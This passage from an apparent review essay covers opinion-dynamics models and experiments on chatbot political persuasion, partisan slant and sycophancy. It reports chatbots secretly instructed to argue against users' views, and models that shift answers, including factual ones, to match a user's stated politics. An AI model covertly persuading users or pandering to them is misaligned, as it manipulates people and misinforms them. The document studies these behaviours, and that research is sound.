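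Edits can also reduce polarisation, and the change is again smooth. Suppose two camps start at 0.25 and 0.75 and each hears only its own members. Without AI, they would stay there. With the values used above, the edits pull both camps towards the same neutral point and narrow the gap from 0.50 to 0.41.

The proof of a single final state applies only when the edited opinion is a linear function of the original. A tool that sharpens opinions might instead move every post above 0.5 to 0.9 and every post below 0.5 to 0.1. People with an initial opinion of 0.5 and an openness of 0.7 could then settle at either 0.78 or 0.22, and a temporary push could move them permanently from one to the other. Real edits are surely less extreme, though the paper opens with an edit of this kind, which turns a mild endorsement of AI in education into an enthusiastic one.

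### People who ignore distant views

In all these averaging rules, people respond more strongly to an opinion the further it is from their own. Bounded-confidence models instead assume that people ignore opinions beyond some distance from their own. In the version by Hegselmann and Krause, each person adopts the average of all opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own, and gives no extra weight to their initial opinion.

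*Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (Rodrigo, 2025) adds an AI that reports the average opinion of the whole community. In simulations with 500 people whose opinions started out scattered between 0 and 1, everyone converged on a single opinion if they always took the AI's answer into account, even with a weight of only 1 per cent. If they used the answer only when it was within $\varepsilon$ of their own opinion, separate clusters usually remained. In these runs, polarisation dropped sharply as $\varepsilon$ increased when people gave the AI little weight, perhaps because a slow pull towards the average gives more people time to join the same cluster.

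A small example shows how a steady pull can produce a sudden merger. Two equal camps stand at 0.2 and 0.8, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.16, so neither camp listens to the other. Everyone gives a weight of 1 per cent to an AI that reports the average, 0.5. The gap between the camps shrinks by 1 per cent per round, from 0.60 to just under 0.16 after 132 rounds. The camps are then within range of each other, and they merge completely in the next round. They stay merged even if the AI later disappears, but if it disappears after round 131, they stay just over 0.16 apart indefinitely.

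Abrupt depolarisation that outlasts its cause is therefore possible without a sine, a second topic or fixed convictions. However, the result depends on people listening to an AI whose view is 0.3 from their own while ignoring other people at the same distance. If they treat the AI like anyone else, the depolarisation does not occur in this example.

An AI with a fixed position of its own is a different case. Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, added a group of radicals, whose opinion stays fixed at 0.9, to a population of 50 ordinary people. A single leader who counts as several people has the same effect as the group, and so would a chatbot that sends everyone a constant signal. For some values of $\varepsilon$, a few radicals won over nobody, but above a certain number they suddenly won over everyone, and with still more radicals the number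 of converts suddenly fell again.

This happens because a strong signal can separate the people it reaches from the people it does not. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, Ann is at 0.55, Ben is at 0.72 and a chatbot is at 0.9. Ben hears both Ann and the chatbot, but Ann hears only Ben. If the chatbot counts as one person, Ben moves slowly enough for Ann to follow him until she can hear the chatbot too, and both end at 0.9. If the chatbot counts as eight people, Ben moves to 0.847 in the first round while Ann reaches only 0.635. They are now too far apart to hear each other, so Ann stays at 0.635.

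Hegselmann ran each combination of settings only once, from evenly spaced opinions, so the exact positions of the jumps may not be reliable. The mechanism doesn't depend on those details, as Ann and Ben show. The mechanism contradicts the social compass model, where a stronger pull towards a shared position never leaves people less united.

Rival chatbots could make the outcome even harder to predict. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) adds two competing groups of stubborn people to a bounded-confidence model. Small changes in the settings could change which group attracted everyone else. In a range of circumstances, the stubborn groups made the rest of the population more moderate.

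The case for taking these jumps seriously depends on whether people have a cut-off. Takács and colleagues found no sign of one in their experiment, but outside the laboratory people can avoid those they disagree with, which has much the same effect as ignoring them.

### Polarisation that conversation creates

The models so far start with a divided population and ask what could unite it. Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence of polarized ideological opinions in multidimensional topic spaces*, instead start with mostly mild opinions and let conversation create the camps. For two topics, with opinions $x$ and $y$, their rule for the first is

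$$\dot x_i=-x_i+K\sum_j A_{ij}\tanh\!\big(\kappa\,[x_j+c\,y_j]\big)$$

and the rule for the second is the same with $x$ and $y$ exchanged. The term $-x_i$ makes opinions fade towards neutral if nobody talks. $K$ is the strength of social influence, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 while $i$ and $j$ are in contact and 0 otherwise. The S-shaped function $\tanh$ levels off, which limits the influence of extreme opinions. $\kappa$ is how controversial the topics are, and $c$ is how far they overlap, in the sense that an argument about one also bears on the other.

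In one model, two people on the same side of an issue push each other further in that direction. They also meet more often than people who disagree, because the probability of contact falls steeply with the distance between opinions. In simulations with 1,000 people, opinions on uncontroversial topics converged on a neutral consensus. Opinions on controversial topics split into four camps if the topics did not overlap and into two if they overlapped substantially. The switch from four camps to two happens abruptly at a particular degree of overlap.

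In a model with three topics, Baumann and colleagues found that two entirely unrelated issues become aligned if each overlaps with the third. A chatbot that supplied arguments connecting separate issues could therefore align them across a population even if it took no side on any of them.

The neutral consensus breaks down at a threshold:

$$\kappa_c=\frac{1}{2Kn\langle a\rangle(1+c)}$$

Here $n$ is how many people an active person contacts at a time, and $\langle a\rangle$ is how often people are active on average. Doubling social influence halves the threshold, so people polarise over less controversial topics. In the social compass model, by contrast, enough social influence ends polarisation. Stronger influence draws the camps together in that model because everyone hears everyone, but drives them apart in this one because people hear mostly their own side. A chatbot that replaced conversation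 between people would therefore repolarise a population in the social compass model and depolarise it in this one.

Baumann and colleagues did not include an outside influence, but one is easy to add to a simplified version in which each camp hears only its own members. This version reproduces their threshold. If we set $2Kn\langle a\rangle$ to 1, as they do in mapping the model's states, and write $g$ for $\kappa/\kappa_c$, a camp with the same opinion $x$ on both topics settles where

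$$x=\tanh(gx)+h$$

and $h$ is the chatbot's pull towards being in favour of both. Someone who talked to nobody else would settle at $h$.

| Controversialness relative to threshold (g) | Camps without a chatbot | Pull at which the opposed camp collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +0.50 and −0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | +0.86 and −0.86 | 0.14 |
| 2.0 | +0.96 and −0.96 | 0.27 |

If the pull is weaker than the value in the last column, members of the opposed camp keep each other on their side and only moderate their views. Above that value, they can't hold each other there, and the whole camp joins the other. Everyone then remains in favour of both topics, even if the chatbot disappears.

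In the social compass model, a chatbot that sides with one of two exactly opposed camps has almost no effect, but with reinforcement it can end their polarisation abruptly and permanently. This model therefore also produces abrupt change and hysteresis, but under different conditions.

*Ideological polarization in static networks* (2025) also found history dependence in a model of several topics, but with contacts that never change. The same settings could support consensus, polarisation on one topic, or polarisation on two topics, with the divisions either aligned or cross-cutting.

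Baumann and colleagues supported their model by showing that pairs of questions in the American National Election Studies fall into patterns like those in the simulations. The match is loose, because opinions in the model's two-camp state have a correlation of almost 1, while the aligned pair they chose as an illustration has a correlation of 0.44. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether reinforcement produced the pattern. The social compass model starts from similar data without explaining how the camps arose.

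### A message that competes with other people

In *Social clustering reinforces external influence on the majority opinion model*, Van Santen, Ryckebusch and Rocha (2024) found that a stronger message does not always increase agreement with it, or agreement overall. Each person in their model is either for or against. One person at a time reconsiders and switches with a probability equal to the share of their contacts who disagree with them. An outside source then promotes "for".

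In the "push" version, only people who are against notice the source. They give it a share $q$ of their attention and their contacts the rest. The source has a strength $E$ between 0 and 1, which is the probability that someone who listened to nothing else would switch. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, the share of people in favour, $a$, then changes at the rate

$$\dot a=q\,(1-a)(E-a)$$

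so it moves towards $E$, and $q$ affects only the speed.

Suppose half the population is in favour and $E$ is 0.2. An opponent who listened only to contacts would switch with probability 0.5. If the source takes half of the opponent's attention, that probability drops to 0.35, because the source is less persuasive than the contacts it displaces. Supporters still switch away with probability 0.5, so support falls until it reaches 20 per cent, which is lower than it would have been without the campaign.

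As $E$ increases from 0 to 1, the population moves from consensus against the message to an even split at 0.5, and then to consensus in favour of it. Van Santen and colleagues saw this pattern in simulated networks of 1,000 people who gave the source a large share of their attention. In the "nudge" version, the source also discourages supporters from switching away, and average support does not fall below half. So a chatbot that argued only with opponents could backfire in cases where one that also talked to supporters would not.

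In the well-mixed case, opinion responds smoothly to the outside source. If the source disappears, people go back to copying their contacts, and the share in favour stays on average where the source left it. Hubs make it easier for consensus to form in the social compass model, but in this model they weaken the source's effect. Groups of contacts who all know each other strengthen it.

### Populations of language models

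Some researchers replace the equations with language models that play people and argue in ordinary sentences. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, 2026) reports that a few well-placed, very active accounts with extreme opinions noticeably increased polarisation in such a simulation. These simulations are weak evidence about people because their results partly reflect the habits of the language model. When Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, ran the same debates on the same networks with two language models, opinions developed in substantially different ways. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) cites work by Chuang and colleagues in which a bias towards accurate information led simulated people to consensus whatever character they were playing.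 *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites evidence that models told to argue for a perspective drift back towards their own biases. A sudden consensus among simulated people could therefore result from the language model's training.

### The assumptions that decide the outcome

Whether a jump is possible depends largely on how influence changes with the distance between opinions. If people respond in proportion to that distance and keep some weight on their initial opinions, a small pull has a proportionate effect, which fades once the pull ends. Jumps appear in models where influence weakens, stops or levels off as opinions move apart, because two groups can then stay apart until something brings them close enough to converge or overcomes one group's resistance.

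| Model | What a chatbot is in it | Can polarisation change abruptly? | Can the effect outlast the chatbot? | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social compass | A pull on orientation | Yes, mainly with cross-cutting topics | Yes, in a range of social influence | People who half-agree influence each other most, and conviction never changes |
| Logically linked topics | A participant who never changes | No | No, if people are somewhat stubborn | Influence grows in proportion to disagreement |
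| AI-edited messages | A slant in what people see of each other | No, if edits follow a straight line | No, under the same condition | Edits shift opinions without sharpening them |
| Bounded confidence | A summary of opinion or a constant signal | Yes | Yes | People ignore views too far from their own |
| Reinforcement | A constant pull on opinions | Yes, even with aligned topics | Yes | People mostly hear their own side, and agreement strengthens opinions |
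| Majority model with an outside source | A source that competes with contacts for attention | No, if everyone meets everyone | Yes | People copy others and have no initial opinion to return to |

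## How far chatbots move individual opinions

Most of these models need a figure for how strongly a chatbot shifts each user's opinions. Researchers have measured shifts in many trials, from almost nothing to a quarter of the opinion scale. The effects are largest in conversations that researchers arranged for the purpose and smallest when people use a chatbot much as they please.

### One conversation about one topic

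*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular stance, and rated it again. The three experiments covered 707 issues and 19 language models. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but many people took part more than once, so the total represents 42,357 individuals. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

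Talking with a chatbot moved participants an average of 9.4 points towards its stance, compared with people who had no such conversation. Those who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved 15.2 points, partly because they had more room to move. Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with the same model added only 2.9.

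How a company trained its model made more difference than the model's size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, while the August 2024 version, which Hackenburg and colleagues believe was equally large, moved them by 8.6. They estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add 1.6 points. A company could therefore change how persuasive its chatbot is to all its users at once by updating it, whether or not it meant to.

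Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The pull in the social compass model is equally strong for all users, which would be a poor approximation if persuasion depended heavily on such tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

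The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also made the chatbots less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that an automated fact-checker rated as accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. Telling one model to make up information led it to make more inaccurate claims but didn't make it more persuasive. A rule that chatbots must be accurate might therefore make them only modestly less persuasive.

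Chatbots' effects on opinions of candidates varied widely between countries. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes a companion study in *Nature* of three national elections. In a sample of more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot promoting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one promoting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In samples of 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans may have had unusually settled opinions of the two candidates, but the comparison can't establish that.

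The models in those experiments are now old. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested two newer ones on 1,000 people from the survey site Prolific. The topic was universal basic income, a regular and unconditional payment to everyone, and the chatbot argued against each person's existing view. One conversation moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. If answers were spread as widely as in the main trial described below, these effects would be about 19 and 28 points out of 100, compared with 15 points for the British participants who initially disagreed. Better models may not fully explain the larger effects, because few Americans have firm views on universal basic income.

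Chatbots can change people's opinions even when people know they are being persuaded. Waldron reports that everyone in the *Science* and *Nature* studies knew they were talking to an AI. Suspicion seems to help people resist. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which chatbots were less persuasive when people perceived them as politically biased, and one by Orchinik and Rand, in which a brief lesson about AI gave some protection. But in the trial by Velez and colleagues, participants recognised that an openly persuasive chatbot was trying to persuade them and still moved a long way towards its position.

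Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 per cent of the original shift remained a month after people talked with GPT-4o. If the shift fades at a steady rate, losing about 60 per cent in a month, one unit of time in the social compass model would be roughly a month. This estimate is loose because the model assumes that people return all the way to their initial opinion, and a single follow-up can't show whether they do.

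### Eight weeks of unannounced argument

In all these experiments, the researchers made sure that the conversation took place. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when users decide whether to have it. They built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and image features like those of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the platform, 3,160 people entered the main trial, which ran from August to September 2026.

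For 1,422 participants, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income. It could do so in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only after the conversation had touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or automation. The other 1,738 participants used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, 632 of this second group had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. All participants received a small payment for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

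The eight weeks of unannounced argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 of a point on a five-point scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, and seven weekly surveys during that period detected no effect. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a referendum. The unannounced arguments shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

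One reason for the gap is that many users never saw the argument. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned universal basic income to only a third of the users it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic conversations on the home page. By the end, 40 per cent of the treated users still had not come across the topic.

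Exposure explains less of the gap than this suggests. The chatbot had reached about half of users with an argument for its assigned side, so Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by that share to estimate the effect on the people it argued with. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. An earlier trial on the same platform helps to separate the causes. The researchers paid all participants to discuss social media, and for about a week the chatbot secretly presented half of them with a favourable view of social media and mental health and the rest with a balanced view.

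| How people met the argument | Topic | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced, in conversations on subjects the users chose | Universal basic income | 0.03 |
| The same, counting only users the chatbot argued with | Universal basic income | 0.07 |
| Unannounced, in conversations the researchers paid for | Social media and mental health | 0.17 |
| Openly, in one conversation | Universal basic income | 0.36 |

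The third row suggests that a chatbot with a hidden aim can still persuade people if they discuss the topic at some length. In ordinary use, they discussed it only briefly. The sentences that mentioned universal basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, and the average treated user had about 2.2 such conversations. That makes roughly 120 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 in the single open conversation.

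Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many treated users had last read an argument weeks before the final survey. Among those who had given the chatbot a chance to present an argument within the previous 24 hours, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.14 after allowing for the chances it hadn't used. These users may have differed from the rest in other ways, since they were not assigned to talk about the economy that day. But it would not be surprising if the effect faded. The shift on social media fell from 0.17 to 0.10 within three weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

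Velez and colleagues conclude that opportunities for covert persuasion are rare, but their own figures leave some doubt about this. Their classifier found about 18 openings per user during the eight weeks, and the chatbot mentioned universal basic income in only 11 per cent of those conversations. The researchers had chosen to limit such mentions to avoid suspicion, which also reduced exposure. A company that accepted a higher risk of discovery could reach people far more often.

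That would probably put some users off. Even with the restrained instruction, treated users were somewhat more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were all between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. Treated users did not send noticeably fewer messages during the trial, but participants were being paid to stay in it.

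### What the field trial leaves open

The trial's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed 903 people away from universal basic income and 519 towards it. Such pushes bring the two sides closer together but largely cancel out in the population's average. The trial did not test pushing everyone the same way, as a company with a political aim would and as the chatbot added to the social compass model does.

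The trial also could not measure what happens when people pass their opinions on to others. The researchers invited nearly five million voters to get 3,160 participants, so few participants would have had friends using the same chatbot. The 0.034 is therefore an estimate of only the direct push. In the aligned population at a social influence of 0.9, people's influence on each other made the response more than eight times as large as the direct push. A shift of 1 point out of 100 would also tip some of the cross-cutting populations described earlier if they were already close to their threshold.

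Persuasion was probably easier because the topic was basic income. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have supported something like it, so people can't simply follow their party. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues and in prominent elections. The American results for Harris and Trump fit this, but the Canadian and Polish results show that people aren't always hard to persuade during an election campaign.

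A chatbot that slanted left or right across many topics would have many more chances to influence users than one that promoted a single policy. No trial has tested whether small pushes on several topics add up. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would also have more chances to notice such a slant. They used only an instruction to the chatbot, whereas a company could train its model to be more persuasive or steer it towards biased sources.

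The participants also differed from typical voters. About half were Democrats and only 16 per cent were Republicans, and they voted more regularly than other people on the electoral rolls. They knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material.

### How often people talk to chatbots about politics

The most recent usage figures count conversations rather than people. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 US conversations from the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues report that 5.75 per cent of them touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01 per cent the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

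At ten conversations a week, these shares would mean the average user touches on politics about once every 12 days and on elections about once every 20 weeks. But this average may not describe a typical user, because the same shares could come from a few people who discuss politics constantly or from many who do so occasionally. Velez and colleagues suspect that the people who bring up politics are mostly the politically engaged, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

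Participants held 202,521 conversations on the study's own platform in eight weeks, about 64 each. The table multiplies that number by each topic's share of conversations.

| Topic | Share of conversations | Conversations per person in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.04% | 0.03 |
| Immigration | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| War in Iran | 0.7% | 0.4 |
| 2026 midterm elections | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| Economic problems | 1.8% | 1.2 |
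| Everyday money and work | 4.5% | 2.9 |

Abortion came up about once for every 40 people. A chatbot that waited for users to mention it would hardly move public opinion on abortion directly, however persuasive it was. Exposure differs by a factor of about 100 between the topics in the first and last rows. A model that applies the same pull to two topics leaves out this difference. A chatbot could pull people towards a particular combination of views on immigration and taxation only if they discussed both with it, or if changing their minds about one also affected their views on the other.

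These proportions could change quickly if chatbots became a normal source of news. Even now, a small share of conversations can be a large number. If users asked how to vote in one of every 10,000 conversations, that would be 100 conversations in every million.

### Moving opponents towards the middle

Some researchers have built chatbots to bring opponents closer together rather than win them over to one side. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two trials in which GPT-4o was instructed to move people towards the middle of a seven-point scale. In the social compass model, such a chatbot would lower people's conviction.

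The first trial, on US support for Ukraine, had 811 American participants, none of whom started at the midpoint. After a conversation of up to six minutes, they were 0.39 of a step closer to the midpoint than people who had talked with a neutral chatbot. The gap between the average liberal and conservative shrank from 1.86 to 1.58 steps. Most people gave the same answer as before, so the average reflects larger moves by a minority. Participants also became slightly less certain of their opinions, as a fall in conviction would imply.

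The "neutral" chatbot was instructed to leave people more confident in their stance, so it was not entirely neutral and could have exaggerated the difference. However, the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change in the group that used it, so most of the effect on that gap seems to be real depolarisation.

In the second trial, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders, who could earn a dollar by succeeding, and with a written list of arguments. People who talked with the chatbot or read the list moved significantly closer to the middle. Those who talked with a human persuader moved less, but the differences between the three groups could be due to chance. As in the British experiments, reading text had much of the effect of a conversation.

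This second result is harder to interpret because every group received some form of persuasion. Walter again left out people who started in the middle. If the remaining participants answered a little carelessly, some would appear more moderate the second time even if nothing had happened in between.

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two experiments that asked 1,035 Americans about Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. A chatbot then argued against each person's most extreme view, except in a control group, which chatted about firefighters instead. Across the two experiments, the counterarguments moved people towards the middle by about 0.28 standard deviations more than the control chat did, or roughly 0.3 of a point on a scale where 5 is the most extreme position. But in the second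 experiment the average participant, controls included, moved by 0.63 of a point, so about half of the apparent depolarisation would have occurred without any counterarguments.

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 527 Americans argue either for or against their own view. Most debated a chatbot that took the opposite side, while 58 wrote an essay alone. Among people defending their own view, those who debated a chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote essays. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot made no significant difference. These comparisons are imprecise because so few people wrote essays, but they fit the idea that chatbots contribute mainly by supplying arguments their users hadn't considered.

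### Dislike does not follow automatically

Moving people closer on an issue did not reliably make them like each other more. In Walter's first trial, participants became more moderate on Ukraine and said they understood opponents slightly better, but they felt no warmer towards them. In the second, people who had talked with the chatbot rated opponents' moral values as closer to their own, by 2.9 points out of 100. When Walter gave participants a dollar to share with someone with the opposing view, all three groups gave 20 to 25 cents on average, with no significant differences. Walter concludes that new information can change some people's opinions and help them understand opponents without improving how they feel about those opponents.

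The chatbot's manner may explain part of this. Hruschka and Appel compared a blunt chatbot with one that acknowledged the user's view and one that also asked questions and listened. The blunt and listening chatbots made people's positions less extreme by about the same amount, but the listening one left people feeling warmer towards human opponents than the blunt one did.

In their first experiment, people who had talked to the acknowledging chatbot scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on warmth towards opponents than those who had talked to the blunt one, but no higher than a control group who had chatted about firefighters. This suggests that the blunt chatbot left people cooler towards opponents than the control conversation did. A chatbot could thus reduce polarisation on the issues while making affective polarisation worse.

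Talking to a chatbot can also change how people feel about the parties without noticeably changing their positions on an issue. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. They measured affective polarisation as how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, a gap of 47.5 points at the start. Talking to an agreeing supporter of the other party reduced this gap by 5.3 points compared with talking to an agreeing supporter of one's own party. Positions on the issue did not move noticeably in any group.

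A supporter of a person's own party who disagreed with them also reduced the difference, by 3.1 points, but mainly because people came to like their own party less. This has little benefit if the aim is to reduce hostility towards opponents.

In the trial by Zhu and colleagues, the two kinds of polarisation fell together among people who defended their own view against a chatbot. They moved towards the other side's view, and the gap between their feelings about the two sides narrowed. Yet their support for democratic norms declined relative to that of people who defended their view in an essay, so warmer feelings do not guarantee better attitudes in other respects.

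The effects on dislike may also be shorter-lived than the effects on opinions. Walter's participants were still closer to the middle on Ukraine a month later. When Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of their participants again after at least four weeks, the reductions in affective polarisation had disappeared. The only effect they could still detect was that people who had met a disagreeing supporter of their own party saw that party as further from their own position.

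## Whether chatbots push users together or apart

The trials in the previous section measured how far a chatbot moves one person. Its effect on polarisation also depends on whether it pushes everyone else the same way.

The table shows what happens to the aligned population of 100 under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with everyone's openness at 0.5, if everyone gives a chatbot 20 per cent of their attention, or if a flattering chatbot takes up no attention but lowers everyone's openness to 0.4. The last column instead gives the threshold in the social compass model for a pull of 0.1 or, for flattery, a 10 per cent rise in conviction.

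| What the chatbot does | Average opinion | Gap between camps | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Takes one camp's side with everyone | 0.17 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Takes each user's own side | 0 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Flatters users, who become less open | 0 | 1.2 | 1.10 |
| Argues against each user's side | 0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

If a chatbot pushes all users towards the same camp, it shifts the average opinion but not the distance between the camps. If it sides with each user instead, the camps move apart, while the opposing pushes cancel out in the average. Flattery has the same effect through a different mechanism.

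In the social compass model, a shared push can still bring aligned camps together if it points across the main divide. The direction in which chatbots lean therefore matters, as well as whether they all lean the same way.

### The slant that chatbots share

In the United States, most chatbots lean left by default. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluation*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) showed 10,007 Americans anonymised answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. According to the Polarization Research Lab, Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, and Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. Perceived slant is an imperfect measure because people can see partisan slant in accurate information.

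A comparison with survey data gives similar results. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 questions from Pew surveys to six models. Depending on the model, the answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 per cent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. These ranges are narrow for models from different companies.

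The slant varies more by topic. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers to Reddit users' questions on 20 disputed policies. The table gives average approval, from 0 to 1, by the rater's side of the issue.

| Answer | Approval on the liberal side | Approval on the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
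| Llama, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Gemini, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Claude, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grok, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT, told to present both sides | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Conservatives approved of most models' default answers on school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech more than liberals did. Grok's average approval was nearly equal between the two groups, but its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

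The chatbots' positions are mostly liberal, with exceptions. In the social compass model, consistently liberal positions would pull users along the main divide and hardly move two opposed camps. An exception such as school vouchers shifts the pull partly across that divide, so it could move them more. Approval is only a rough guide to how far users would move, because people can approve of an answer without changing their views.

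Raters could also disagree sharply about the same answer. When GPT argued the conservative side, conservatives gave it 0.74 and liberals 0.48. Balanced answers also annoyed some people, including one participant who objected to an answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

Chatbots' political lean also depends on the country and the test. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six chatbots' output on the 2026 Swedish election tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

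### Attempts at even-handedness

In July 2025, the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors. Stray and colleagues report that companies have since tuned their models using their own neutrality tests. OpenAI's test, as Timoneda describes it, uses about 500 questions in five versions with different slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its model to argue opposing positions and compares the results.

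These efforts haven't produced steady progress. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores how consistent a model's tone and helpfulness are across pairs of politically opposed requests. GPT-5 scored 65 per cent, GPT-5.2 scored 43 and GPT-5.5 scored 57. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 67.5 per cent, but the later Grok 4.3 scored 48.

However, Westwood and his co-authors found that simply asking a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. The balanced answers that Stray and colleagues tested also came from such an instruction.

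### Different answers for different users

All these measurements describe how chatbots answer users who have said nothing about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models the 500 most partisan survey questions after a sentence stating the asker's politics.

| Who is asking | Share of answers closer to Democrats than Republicans, across six models |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
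| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

A single sentence turned a left-leaning chatbot into a right-leaning one. The default slant may also be partly a response to the presumed audience. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time.

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with chatbots from six developers. A scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. This method is more natural than having the user state their politics outright, which people rarely do.

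On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every user, while Google's Gemma declined to take a position with anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost nobody else, but it did not adopt their view. Grok agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. In the model, GPT's behaviour strengthens the convictions of both camps, and Gemma's has no influence.

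How much a chatbot agrees with its users seems to be largely the developers' choice. All six systems agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of agreeing. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six held the same position whoever was asking. The developers' policy can also change without notice. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives.

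Timoneda also had the users in the abortion conversations ask about gun control, on which they had expressed no view. Only Grok went on accommodating them on the new topic. Inferring a user's view on one topic from their view on another could align the topics more closely.

In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues had a language model play users with five political outlooks in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the simulated users were told to win the chatbot over and, for one measure of agreement, judged their own success.

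Each conversation ended with the same factual questions, and the answers to these are more informative. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US election, ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to over 85 per cent of centrist and liberal users, but to only 60 to 70 per cent of extreme conservatives. Its answers on vaccines and the cause of global warming hardly varied.

Those tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about the 2026 midterm elections. The models always had the same ten search results, and in some trials they also had a one-sentence memory about the user.

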